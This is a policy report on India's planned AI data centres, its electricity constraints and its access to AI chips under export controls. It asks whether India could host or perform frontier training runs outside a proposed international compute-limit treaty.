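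CoreWeave, an American company that rents GPUs to AI developers, announced its first Indian sites in October 2026. It will take space at a campus near Mumbai from AdaniConneX, a joint venture between the Indian conglomerate Adani and the data centre company EdgeConneX. Mint's *AI cloud firm CoreWeave to launch first India data centres with AdaniConneX* reports that CoreWeave plans to use the site for both training and running models. At Colossus 2's ratio of H100-equivalents to megawatts, 240 MW would hold about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and probably more because CoreWeave's Vera Rubin chips are a generation newer. This is the clearest plan for a cluster in India that could do a training run well beyond Grok 4's, and the cluster would open in mid-2028 at the earliest.

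Visakhapatnam, a port in the south-eastern state of Andhra Pradesh, has the largest project backed by a foreign technology company. Outlook Business' *After Google, Reliance Plans to Set Up 1-GW AI Data Centre* reports that Google committed $15 billion to a gigawatt-scale hub there with Adani. A month later, Reliance signed a memorandum with the state government for a separate 1 GW site, a "twin" to its still unbuilt data centre at Jamnagar. The article adds that the projects still needed detailed approvals, land and power.

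A year later, at the same investment summit in Visakhapatnam, the renewable energy company ReNew announced another gigawatt data centre. The company plans to spend ₹67,000 crore on it, or about $7.2 billion, according to Financial Express' *ReNew to invest Rs 80,000 crore in Andhra* (2026). Colossus 2 cost about five times as much for slightly less power, mostly because of its chips. ReNew's budget seems to cover only the building and its electrical equipment, so a tenant would have to bring the GPUs. Google's $15 billion would also fall far short of filling a gigawatt with chips at Colossus 2's price.

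Public information about Tata's project is weaker. Asianet News' Kannada site reports that the Tata Group is building 100 MW for OpenAI and hopes to reach 1 GW. The article also repeats an unverified story about Nvidia's chief executive, so its figures need confirmation from Tata or OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft have pledged large sums but haven't given a power capacity from which the number of chips could be estimated. Mint reports that the two companies and Google have pledged nearly $57 billion for cloud infrastructure in India. If that total includes Google's $15 billion for Visakhapatnam, Amazon and Microsoft have pledged about $42 billion, much of which may go to ordinary cloud computing.

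The Chennai project has fewer chips but is closer to working. Vyoma.AI, part of the engineering group Larsen & Toubro, is assembling 10,000 B300 GPUs there and won an order in November 2026 to install more of them, according to The Free Press Journal's *L&T Bags Large AI Order In Chennai* (2026). If each is about as fast as a B200, the cluster would equal more than 20,000 H100s and could perform about 6×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, six times the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It would need only about 20 of the 250 MW. An Indian group owns the chips, but it has already promised at least some of them for several years to a customer whose main business is inference.

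Adani has the largest plan after Reliance's. Financial Express' *Adani Group, Jabil Inc sign MoU for hardware JV* reports that Adani has promised to spend $100 billion on 5 GW of data centres by 2035, and that in October 2026 it signed a memorandum with the American manufacturer Jabil to assemble AI servers in India. The memorandum is not binding, and Adani would still depend on imported GPUs if the servers were assembled in India.

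These promises are large compared with what India has. Mint, citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reports that India took three decades to build its 2.2 GW of working data centres of every kind. Wood Mackenzie expects 12 GW by 2030, including 6.5 GW for AI, nearly 24 times today's AI capacity. That implies India has roughly 270 MW of AI capacity today, less than a third of Colossus 2. Financial Express gives a lower forecast of 5 to 8 GW in total by 2030, and the low end of that range is less than Wood Mackenzie expects for AI alone.

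The joint venture between Colt, a data centre company, and the Indian property developer RMZ is a more ordinary example of the pace of construction. The companies announced it in 2024, began preparing the ground for their third Mumbai building in December 2025 and started construction in October 2026, after signing a large customer. The building will add 64 MW and bring the campus to 86 MW, according to *Colt DCS, RMZ begin construction of third data centre* (Ayush, 2026). About 22 MW is therefore working now.

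### Who could start a training run

A company that owns or rents the chips can start a training run, but the owner of the building usually cannot. Reliance will control the power, cooling and network connections in the Meta centre, so it could stop Meta's work by shutting them off. It could not train its own model there without Meta's permission to use the chips. Adani will be in a similar position with CoreWeave, and Tata with OpenAI if that project goes ahead as reported.

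The Indian government would have the same one-sided power over foreign-owned chips. It could stop a training run by ordering the operator to cut the electricity. To start one against the owner's wishes, it would have to seize the chips and find engineers who could operate a cluster that someone else had designed, without the supplier's help. Seizing them would also frighten off other foreign investors. That would be a poor way to begin an AI programme, though a government might do it in a war or a comparable emergency.

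The American companies' projects add little to India's own capacity to train outside an agreement. If the United States joined one, it could require Meta, Google, OpenAI and CoreWeave to obey the limits in India as well as at home, and they would have far more to lose in America than in India. If the United States stayed out, the sites could hold very large runs even if India had signed, unless India used its power to stop them. India's membership would matter more in that case, because it could rule out frontier training on several hundred megawatts of capacity.

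CoreWeave is a slightly different case because it rents its chips to others, so a customer would choose the model and the size of the run. But CoreWeave would know how many chips each customer had and for how long, which is enough for the hardware formula. American regulators could ask it to report or refuse large jobs.

That leaves Reliance's own fleet as the largest in Indian hands. Reliance could decide to start a run there, though Google might have some say through Google Cloud's part in the site, and suppliers could attach conditions to the chips. Ambani talks as if he wants independence, saying in February that "India cannot afford to rent intelligence," but his company gives Jio customers free access to Google's Gemini and has a joint venture with Meta to sell services based on Llama, Meta's openly published model. The services it has announced for the Jamnagar chips, such as assistants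 for farmers and small shops in 22 Indian languages, mostly need inference. A 90-day frontier run would use the whole fleet, leaving no chips for those services.

Reliance says it is also hiring AI researchers, and it could train a mid-sized Indian-language model at Jamnagar without much disruption. Such a model could easily exceed 10^24 FLOP, so the MIRI draft's limit is likely to matter to Reliance long before it considers training a frontier model.

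### Would a developer avoiding limits come to India?

Indian companies already offer much of what a foreign developer would need. Reliance sold Meta a package of building, renewable power and network connections, and Jamnagar is close to the landing points of undersea cables. According to Reliance's announcement of the deal, the government treats data centres as strategic national infrastructure and has a long-term policy to attract foreign AI investment.

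Asianet News' Kannada site reports that Washington has imposed stricter chip licences on Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia but not on India. If so, chips are easier to bring into India than into those countries for now. An agreement could quickly reverse that, since the MIRI draft would bar members from selling AI chips to states outside it.

The rent could be tempting too. Anthropic's contract for the Colossus sites is worth $15 billion a year, while the whole of Reliance made a net profit of $10.1 billion in the year to March 2026. Only part of the rent would be profit, but a customer of that size would matter even to India's largest company. However, a developer that had fled an agreement would struggle to pay that much, because members would probably stop it from selling its products in their markets and investors there would be reluctant to fund it. Its most promising source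 of money would be a rich government outside the agreement.

India's big data centre owners have more to lose than to gain from hosting a frontier training run outside the agreement. Reliance is building for Meta and works with Google and Nvidia, and Adani is building for Google and CoreWeave. If they helped a developer escape an agreement that America had joined, they could lose those customers, who would take their chips with them. A smaller Indian company with idle GPUs and no American customers would have less reason to refuse.

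Time is another obstacle. Meta and CoreWeave each expect to wait one and a half to two years for their first buildings. The MIRI draft gives members 120 days to put their clusters under inspection, so a developer that began looking for a site when an agreement took effect would need one already running. CoreWeave's chief executive said in September 2026 that the company was "largely sold out" of capacity. An agreement might free some capacity, since developers in member countries would no longer need it for training, but they could use it to serve their existing models instead.

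A site that could match the frontier would also be easy to find. Members could estimate the size of a 120 MW campus at Jamnagar from satellite images, as Epoch AI does for Colossus 2. They would then know roughly how large a training run it could support, but not whether one was under way.

All these obstacles shrink with the size of the run. A developer who wanted 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI draft's limit, would need about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. The chips would use three to five megawatts, depending on their age, which is a small part of the 22 MW already operating at the Colt campus. From outside, they would look like any other tenant's servers. If India stayed out of an agreement, the developer would not have to wait for Jamnagar or persuade Reliance, because many ordinary data centres with suitable cooling could house the chips.

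## Can India supply the electricity?

India can supply the electricity for one frontier training run. A run the size of Grok 4's on the 120 MW planned at Jamnagar would take 104 days and use about 0.3 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 300 million kilowatt-hours. That is less than 0.02 per cent of the 1,848 TWh that India generated in the year to March 2026, according to the Ministry of Power's *Power Sector at a Glance* (2026). Delivering a steady supply to one place day and night is harder, and doing that for dozens of data centres at once is much harder.

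### National supply and demand

India had about 560 GW of generating capacity in October 2026, according to IANS's *India's installed power capacity rises to 560 GW* (2026). That is about twice the record demand of 270.8 GW, set on 21 May, but nearly 175 GW of the capacity is solar, which does not generate at night. Coal made up 41 per cent of capacity in the Central Electricity Authority's *Installed Capacity (in MW) of the country as on 30.06.2026* (2026). But coal and lignite plants produced about 66 per cent of the electricity between July and September, according to the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air's *Quarterly energy snapshot for India* (Sivalingam, 2026).

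Data centres use very little of this so far. Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, put their share at about 0.5 per cent in October 2026, according to Mint's *India's data centres may consume up to 2% of electricity*. That is about 9 TWh a year, or a constant draw of 1 GW, which matches the figure the power ministry gave parliament in December 2025.

Official projections of data centre power demand for the year to March 2032 rose almost fivefold in seventeen months. A written reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), parliament's upper house, gave 5.64 GW in February 2025. By December the ministry expected 13.56 GW, according to KNN India's *Data Centres Consume 1 GW Power, Demand Seen Rising Over 13 GW* (2025). In July 2026 it projected an additional 26.3 GW from AI data centres alone, according to S&P Global's *India power sector to face 26 GW load from AI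 data centers* (2026). The only forecasts for 2030 are unofficial, such as Wood Mackenzie's 12 GW of capacity and the consultancy Deloitte's 57 TWh of consumption, which Financial Express' *How India is facing 191 TWh electricity demand* quotes. Deloitte's figure equals a constant 6.5 GW.

The 26.3 GW figure is probably too high. According to BTW Media, it is the total for projects that companies have proposed to state authorities, many of which still lack land, power or approvals. It is also well above other official expectations. A constant 26.3 GW would use 230 TWh a year, about 9 per cent of the 2,474 TWh that the government's electricity plan forecasts for 2031-32. Karandikar expects data centres' share to reach only 1 to 2 per cent within about a decade, which would be a constant 3 to 6 GW. Both figures can be right only if companies abandon most of the proposed projects or run them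 far below capacity.

### From the power station to the site

A data centre of nearly a gigawatt needs its own high-voltage substation to connect to the transmission network, the lines that carry power over long distances. India has no national plan for where to put these substations, according to an essay on data centres in the Carnegie India collection *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). Each site's load also falls on one state. A gigawatt is 0.4 per cent of India's record demand but more than 4 per cent of Gujarat's peak of 23 GW. In April 2026 the Central Electricity Authority (CEA), the government's power planning body, urged Maharashtra, Andhra Pradesh, Telangana and Tamil Nadu to add capacity so that data centres would not cause statewide disruptions, according to ThePrint's *Data centre gold rush risks blackouts* (2026).

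Transmission lines usually take longer to build than solar farms, because a solar developer needs one piece of land while a line has to cross the land of many owners. India's solar capacity grew from 150 GW to nearly 175 GW between the end of March and the end of October 2026, or about 16 per cent in seven months. Its transmission network grew from 291,336 to 510,594 circuit-kilometres (the length of the lines multiplied by the number of circuits they carry) between April 2014 and July 2026, according to ProKerala's *Power demand doubles in a decade in India* (2026). That is about 18,000 a year, or 3.5 per cent of the network's present length. S&P Global lists about 70,000 circuit-kilometres under construction, which would take nearly four years at that pace.

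Solar and wind farms therefore produce more power than the grid can carry, and grid operators order them to reduce their output, which is called curtailment. India lost 1,835 gigawatt-hours (GWh) to curtailment in July and August 2026, according to Sivalingam. That is an average of 1.2 GW, and the total is six times the electricity needed for the Grok 4-sized run at Jamnagar. In September India lost another 378 GWh, half of it in Gujarat, according to Business Today's *What made India's net power capacity addition fall to its lowest* (2026). Gujarat's share averaged 260 MW, more than twice the 120 MW planned at Jamnagar, also in Gujarat. A data centre on the same side of a grid bottleneck as the solar and wind farms could use some of this power, but most of it is solar, so the operator would need batteries or another source after dark.

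Evenings are the hardest time for the Indian grid. In summer, net load (demand minus wind and solar output) peaks at around 8 p.m. and is still only 10 per cent lower at 4 a.m. because people leave their air conditioners on, according to the IEA's *India's electricity demand grows at night* (2026). On 21 May, the plants that operators can turn up on demand reached 90 per cent of their available capacity, which left little room for a breakdown. A data centre draws as much power at 8 p.m. as at noon, so each new one raises the evening peak.

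A training run could avoid the evening peak, since its operator can save the model's state and stop for a few hours. Pausing for four hours every evening would make the run 20 per cent longer and leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle for a sixth of the time, so a company would do it only if the grid operator insisted. Pausing is harder for a data centre that serves users, because people use the model in the evening too.

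India's electricity supply has become much more reliable. It fell 10.1 per cent short of demand in the year to March 2010, but 0.03 per cent short in the year to March 2026, according to the Ministry of Power. The national figure is a poor guide to faults on particular lines, though, and Singh and colleagues note that data centres routinely switch to diesel generators when the grid fails. Fuel supply is another weak point. At the end of September 2026 power stations held 21 million tonnes of coal, 36 per cent of the amount they should hold, because they had burned coal faster than trains delivered it. An outage would delay a training run but rarely ruin it, because engineers regularly save copies of the model and can restart from the latest one.

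Water is the last constraint, because many data centres evaporate it to cool their chips. The Carnegie India essay estimates that each megawatt uses 25.5 million litres a year, or 25.5 billion for a gigawatt site. The essay's national estimate of 150 billion litres in 2025 is about four times what that rate gives for the 1.5 GW then in place, so it may include water used by power stations. Most Indian data centres are in Mumbai, Delhi, Chennai, Hyderabad and Bengaluru, which are all short of water. A coastal site such as Jamnagar or Visakhapatnam could desalinate seawater. At a typical 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, this would add only about 1 per cent to a gigawatt site's electricity use. Water could therefore rule out some cities, but it would not stop a company that could choose its location.

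### What a 1 GW site would need

A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 TWh. That would nearly double the electricity that Indian data centres use, but it is only 0.47 per cent of India's generation in the year to March 2026. Between July and September 2026, India generated about 53 TWh (11 per cent) more than in the same months of 2025. That increase is enough to run six such sites for a year.

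Running the site on solar power takes much more than 1 GW of panels. Sivalingam gives a load factor of 18.3 per cent for Indian solar plants between July and September, meaning that they produced 18.3 per cent of what they would have at full output around the clock. At that rate, 1 GW of panels yields about 4.4 GWh a day, while the site needs 24 GWh. If the panels power the site directly for eight hours a day, batteries must supply the other 16 GWh. If the batteries lose 10 per cent of the energy put into them, the panels must produce nearly 26 GWh a day, which takes about 6 GW of solar capacity.

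Reliance's memorandum with Andhra Pradesh pairs a 1 GW data centre with 6 GWp of solar, according to Outlook Business. That may be too little. It would be just enough if official statistics also measured capacity in GWp, the output of the panels in full sun, but they seem to count the smaller output that a plant can send to the grid. The IEA says that India added 50 GW of solar in 2025, while the Press Information Bureau's *India's Energy Journey* (2026) gives just over 37 GW, and the gap probably reflects this difference. If so, Reliance's 6 GWp would count as about 4.4 GW and produce 7.1 TWh a year, 81 per cent of what the site needs before battery losses. The true yield over a year is probably somewhat higher, because the monsoon lowers the load factor used here. A 1 GW data centre probably needs 6 to 8 GWp of panels and at least 16 GWh of batteries.

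The batteries are the harder part. In October 2026, all of India's working grid batteries together held 9.1 GWh, little more than half of what this one site would need. Reliance could avoid most of the battery cost by selling surplus power to the grid at noon and buying power back at night. Coal plants would then supply much of its power at night, and the site would need a stronger grid connection than if it had no solar, because at noon it would have to send out about 4 GW, four times what the data centre draws.

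### Ways round the grid

A company can avoid some of these delays by building or reserving its own supply, which Indian regulators call captive power. Solar with batteries is probably the fastest new source. The IEA gives a median construction time of about 275 days for large batteries, less than half the time Reliance has allowed for the Meta centre. The company would still have to find land and connect the panels to the site. Andhra Pradesh added 3.9 GW of renewable capacity in the year to March 2026, nearly four times as much as the year before. Reliance's solar project there would be larger than that.

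SpaceXAI used gas to power Colossus 2 quickly. India has little gas and imports much of what it burns. Imported gas cost about $21 per million British thermal units in July 2026, after the conflict with Iran had disrupted supplies. Gas turbines are also scarce. But India already has about 20 GW of gas plants, which ran at only 18 per cent of capacity between July and September. Their owners are closing some of them because they cannot compete with coal and solar.

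The price of gas matters much less for a training run. An efficient plant burns about 7 million British thermal units per megawatt-hour, so at the July price the fuel for a Grok 4-sized run at Jamnagar would cost about $44 million. The site would cost about $4.6 billion at the price Colossus 2's owner paid per H100-equivalent. A company in a hurry could therefore pay for an idle plant that no electricity distributor would want, provided the plant still worked and a pipeline could supply it.

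Coal is the most secure option. India's coal-fired power stations burned roughly 0.7 kilograms of coal per kilowatt-hour between July and September, so a gigawatt site would need about 6 million tonnes a year. India mines more than a billion. Sanctions on fuel would do little to stop a coal-powered site, whereas a site that ran on imported gas would depend on foreign sellers. New coal plants are slow to build. About 44 GW were under construction in August 2026, and 90 per cent of that was less than half finished. A data centre could buy power from an existing plant much sooner, but on summer evenings this would take power from other customers.

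Nuclear reactors would suit a data centre well because they run day and night, and Indian law now lets private companies own them. Until Parliament passed the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act in December 2025, only state-controlled companies could run nuclear power stations. Private companies can now apply for licences to build and operate them, according to the Press Information Bureau. The Act caps total liability for one accident at 300 million Special Drawing Rights (a little over $400 million), unless the government sets another amount. It also gives the nuclear regulator statutory status.

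The law came too late to help a training run this decade. India had 8.78 GW of nuclear capacity in July 2026 and expects 22.38 GW by 2031-32, mostly from reactors that state companies had planned before the law was passed. The government wants at least five small reactors of Indian design by 2033. A company that applied for a licence now would be unlikely to have power before the 2030s.

### One site or a whole industry

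The table shows what three sizes of data-centre load would need to run all year. The panel and battery figures are for running them on solar power alone.

| | 120 MW | 1 GW | 26.3 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponds to | Jamnagar's first phase | Reliance's Andhra Pradesh plan | Official projection for 2031-32 |
| Electricity in a year | 1.05 TWh | 8.76 TWh | 230 TWh |
| Share of 2025-26 generation | 0.06% | 0.47% | 12% |
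| Solar panels | 0.7 to 1 GWp | 6 to 8 GWp | 160 to 210 GWp |
| Batteries | 2 GWh | 16 GWh | 420 GWh |
| Water | 3 billion litres | 25.5 billion litres | 670 billion litres |

The 120 MW site needs either about a fifth as many batteries as India already operates or a small share of one coal plant's output. A determined company could arrange either in one to two years, during construction of the building. A gigawatt would take longer, perhaps three or four years if it needed new lines, but the government could shorten that by making it a priority and reserving the output of existing plants. On these numbers, a lack of electricity would not prevent an Indian company from repeating the largest run of 2025, and it probably would not prevent one run at the scale of Colossus 2.

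The whole industry cannot take these shortcuts, because its sites would be competing for the same spare plants and substations. Powering 26.3 GW from solar alone would take almost as many panels as the country has now, and almost three times the 151 GWh of battery capacity for which India had issued tenders by August 2026. In practice, coal would supply part of the power, and the CEA says it has already included data centres in its plans. The Tribune's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 24–26 GW* reports that the CEA's chairperson, Ghanshyam Prasad, told the news agency ANI in October that even 24 to 26 GW would be a small share of total demand. He may be right about the yearly total, but the lines and the night-time supply would probably not be ready until the early 2030s, and data centres would have to wait for them.

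Electricity would matter more if an Indian developer tried to keep up with the frontier year after year. The largest sites are growing faster than chips are becoming more efficient, so each may need several gigawatts by 2028. Four gigawatts at Jamnagar would be 17 per cent of Gujarat's present peak demand. An agreement that stopped AI developers elsewhere from advancing the frontier would remove the pressure to keep up. A training run at the MIRI draft's limit needs less than half a megawatt.

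In a shortage, the government would have to decide who goes without power. It could protect one gigawatt for a project it considered strategic, because that is about 0.4 per cent of the record peak demand. Protecting 26 GW on a hot night in May would mean cutting power to millions of homes to keep data centres running, many of them for American companies.

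## Could India get the chips if other states tried to withhold them?

As of December 2026, Indian companies can buy almost any AI chip they can afford, because the United States does not require a licence for most exports to India. If the United States restricted these exports, India could not make replacements this decade. But the chips already in the country would keep working, and a few hundred of them would be enough to exceed the limits in the draft treaties.

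### Where AI chips come from

The American companies Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the chips that train frontier models, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The fast memory next to each processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A handful of companies in a few countries therefore control the supply.

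American law covers most of this chain. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for a chip that a foreign factory makes with American technology, even if the chip never enters the United States. Under a worldwide rule that BIS kept in November 2026, the chip stays subject to American export controls after a foreign company builds it into its own server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Assembling servers in India, as Adani hopes to do with Jabil, would not avoid such a rule.

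### What India makes and plans to make

Chip makers label each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, in nanometres (nm). Smaller nodes fit more transistors into the same area. Nvidia's current AI chips use 4 nm technology, and the newest phone chips use 2 nm. India's only plant that covers the whole process from design to testing is the state-owned Semi-Conductor Laboratory in Mohali, which runs a 180 nm line, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world*.

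The government has approved 12 semiconductor projects since 2023. The five in commercial production all package or test chips rather than make them. Only one of the 12 is a silicon factory, or fab, which Tata Electronics is building at Dholera in Gujarat with Taiwan's Powerchip (PSMC) for ₹91,526 crore (about $9.8 billion). It should eventually produce 50,000 wafers a month at nodes from 28 to 110 nm.

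Reports differ on how advanced the fab's first chips will be. In July 2026 Hsiao reported in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm* that it would start at 90 nm, not the 28 nm that Tata had promoted. Two months later Tata Electronics' chief executive, Randhir Thakur, said the project was on schedule, and *Tata Electronics’ Dholera fab, Assam packaging plant on track* (The New Indian Express, 2026) listed 90, 55 and 28 nm as the initial nodes. The electronics minister, Vaishnaw, expects the first wafer in 2028, according to *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

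A 28 nm fab could still make a slow AI chip. Google's first one, which it began using in 2015, was a 28 nm design that could run trained models but not train them. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a twentieth of an H100's speed. If an Indian company designed a 28 nm chip that could train models at half the speed of Google's chip, about 14,000 of them would match the 320 H100s needed for a 90-day run at the MIRI draft's limit. At 100 chips per wafer, making them would take 140 wafers, less than 1 per cent of Dholera's planned monthly output. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 7 million chips, and linking so many slow chips would waste much of their speed.

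So the fab would have enough capacity for a run at the treaty's limit, but India would still need a chip design, software for the chip, and memory. India does not make memory (Micron's Gujarat plant packages memory from factories abroad). The fab also relies on PSMC's technology and on foreign chemicals. Asianet Newsable's *Tata Electronics Accelerates Dholera Semiconductor Fab Development* (2026) lists Japan's Sumitomo Chemical as a supplier of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits. India is therefore very unlikely to make its own training chip before 2030, and a broad embargo would delay one further.

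The government's longer-term plan is Semicon 2.0, which the Cabinet approved on 15 July 2026 with a budget of ₹1.27 lakh crore (about $13.7 billion), according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). It includes a roadmap to 3 nm and 2 nm chips, but the whole budget is only 1.4 times the cost of the Dholera fab, and Vaishnaw describes the government's programme as a 20-year effort. India would also need ASML's machines, and the Dutch government could block their sale.

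Indian institutes have designed processors, including the SHAKTI family from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and VEGA from the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing. Both use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor follows, so their designers need no licence from a foreign company such as Arm. But they are general-purpose processors and lack the thousands of arithmetic units in a GPU. They could control an AI accelerator (a chip built to train or run models) but not replace one.

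India has the engineers to design its own AI chip. Outlook India's *Will India Join The AI High Table With Pax Silica?* puts nearly a fifth of the world's chip designers in India, most of them working for American companies. An Indian company could hire some of them, design a modern accelerator and pay TSMC to make it. Since November 2026, however, a chip factory anywhere has needed an American licence to ship such chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Only designers based in Taiwan or in two groups of countries, A:1 and A:5, can be authorised. The United States put India in A:5 in 2018, so an Indian designer should qualify, but BIS could change that. The company would therefore still depend on TSMC and the US government, though no longer on Nvidia.

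### How the American rules have changed

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. India faced no similar limit until January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for most of the world, while giving 18 close allies nearly unrestricted access and shutting out embargoed countries such as China and Russia. India was in the middle group, with Israel and Singapore.

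Das Gupta reported in *US restrictions on exports of AI chips likely to hurt India* that buyers in that group could import up to 1,700 GPUs a year freely. A company that wanted more would need American authorisation, and its yearly cap would rise from 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. American cloud companies could place no more than 7 per cent of their computing capacity in any one such country. Experts in the United States attributed India's place in the group to its closeness to Russia and doubts about how well it controlled technology. An Indian ministry official conceded there might be "some impact", and the president of an Indian electronics industry body expected the harm to begin in 2027.

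Those limits would have slowed the growth of India's data centres without ruling out frontier training. The 2027 cap is twice the 160,000 H100s needed to match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days, although the company would have needed US authorisation first. Even the 1,700 licence-free GPUs, if they were H100s, could perform 5×10^24 FLOP in 90 days, five times the MIRI draft's limit for new training runs.

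The rule never took effect. In May 2025, days before it was due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it only in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Chinese companies had meanwhile been renting American chips in Singapore and elsewhere.

The rule that replaced it took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly targets that practice. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre provides companies based in China or other restricted countries with more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Almost all exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, as exports to about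 40 other countries already did. India is not on the new list.

Indian data centres will have to check who owns their customers. If a data centre refuses to tell a supplier, American law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher at an American think tank, told Hindustan Times that the check could be as simple as collecting basic customer information (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). The rule partly closes the gap that Rhodium Group expected Chinese developers to exploit in India. Those developers can still rent a few hundred chips, and 750 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in about 39 days.

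Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips for American audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The requirement probably covers providers like Yotta. If so, American officials will know where many of India's largest clusters are long before anyone signs an agreement.

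India's access to chips now depends on staying off a list that the United States can add countries to under the November rule. The rule took effect three days after BIS released it, with public comments to follow. Fedasiuk thinks other markets may need attention later, though he considers India's power grid a bigger problem than smuggling.

### What Pax Silica promises

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). India joined on 20 February 2026, according to Roy's *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (2026).

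The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains almost no obligations and relies on verbs such as "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". In the passage most useful to India, the signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but the passage gives no number of chips, no deadline and no remedy if access stops. On export controls, they say only that they understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

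India and the United States also signed a joint statement, the AI Opportunity Partnership, which is closer to India's immediate needs. They plan to cooperate on access to computing power and processors, and pledge to adopt rules that favour innovation and investment, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. They also say that a significant risk to the free world is failing to lead in AI, not AI's advancement. That view would make it hard for either government to sign a limit on training, but the statement does not forbid it.

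Indian commentators disagree about whether India lost some of its strategic autonomy, its doctrine of not binding itself to any one power, by joining Pax Silica. Bhushan, in *Pax Silica*, argues that it did because members must accept American standards and oversight, but the declaration's text does not support this. His stronger objection is that members have no protection if their relations with Washington deteriorate. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, replies that Pax Silica is a practical coalition, not a form of supranational government, and that American cooperation has in effect raised India from the middle group of the Diffusion Rule. Both can be right, since joining restricted India's legal freedom very little and gave it very little legal security.

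Outlook India raises the stronger worry that, if India builds its industry around American technology, the United States could later use that dependence as leverage in a dispute over trade or defence. But India already depended on American chips before it signed. Bhandari (2026) points out in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that India's computing power comes from Nvidia's GPUs and Google's AI chips. In March, three months before India lost access to some American AI models, he argued that Washington should at least assure partners that it would not withdraw its technology arbitrarily. India has no public assurance of that kind for chips.

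If the United States joined an agreement on AI training, Pax Silica would make it easier to enforce. Pax Silica's signatories include several countries that supply chips, memory or materials, and Taiwan and the Netherlands took part in its launch without signing. These countries could agree to refuse sales to countries outside the training agreement, and "trusted partner" could come to mean a country that had accepted the agreement's limits.

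### How long would the chips already in India last?

A cut-off would stop new chips from arriving but would not remove those already in India. How long those chips would be useful depends on how many there are, how quickly they fail, whether their software still works and what their owners want to train.

Suppose India had 100,000 Indian-owned H100-equivalents when exports stopped at the end of 2026. This excludes chips that American companies own in India, because those companies would follow American law. The figure is generous because it is only a little less than the sum of the 45,000 GPUs onboarded by June, the 10,000 newer chips that Larsen & Toubro is installing at Chennai and Reliance's first fleet at Jamnagar, and some of these chips have not been installed.

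Operators rarely publish how many chips they lose, so any failure rate is a guess. The table assumes that 10 per cent of the working chips fail for good each year and, as before, that a training run lasts 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The fourth column also assumes that the largest training runs keep growing fivefold each year, which may not happen.

| End of year | Working H100-equivalents | 90-day run | Largest run in the world, if growth continued | Gap |
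|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100,000 | 3.1×10^26 FLOP | 5.6×10^27 FLOP | 18 times |
| 2027 | 90,000 | 2.8×10^26 FLOP | 2.8×10^28 FLOP | 100 times |
| 2029 | 73,000 | 2.3×10^26 FLOP | 7×10^29 FLOP | 3,000 times |

If developers elsewhere kept training larger models, India's stock of chips would be far behind within a year, mostly because of that growth rather than chip failures. Even if the largest training runs only doubled in size each year, the gap would be about 200-fold in 2029. This would be the likely outcome if the United States cut India off over an unrelated dispute and there were no international agreement.

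An agreement that bound the United States and China would stop that growth, so India's old chips would keep most of their relative value. India could use them to catch up with the best models of 2026. If algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues estimate, a run of 2.3×10^26 FLOP in 2029 would be worth about 6×10^27 FLOP at 2026 efficiency, roughly the size of the largest run in the first row. But the MIRI draft would restrict research on better algorithms in member states, where most of that research now happens, so India would have to make much of the progress itself, probably more slowly.

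In theory, India's stock of chips could perform training runs just above the treaty's limit for decades. All 100,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, and the 59,000 left after five years would need twelve hours. Even if 30 per cent of the remaining chips failed every year, more than 320 would still work after 16 years. Other problems would appear long before then, but an embargo that began at the end of 2026 would not by itself keep India's training runs below 10^24 FLOP this decade.

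Spare parts would be the first of those problems. A cluster also needs network switches, optical cables, cooling pumps and circuit boards, and a failed switch can idle many working GPUs. Engineers could reuse parts from broken servers, which would shrink the cluster but keep the rest running. Bhandari notes that Indian companies are among the world's top ten suppliers of backup power systems and switchgear, so India could replace some of the electrical equipment. Network chips would be much harder to replace.

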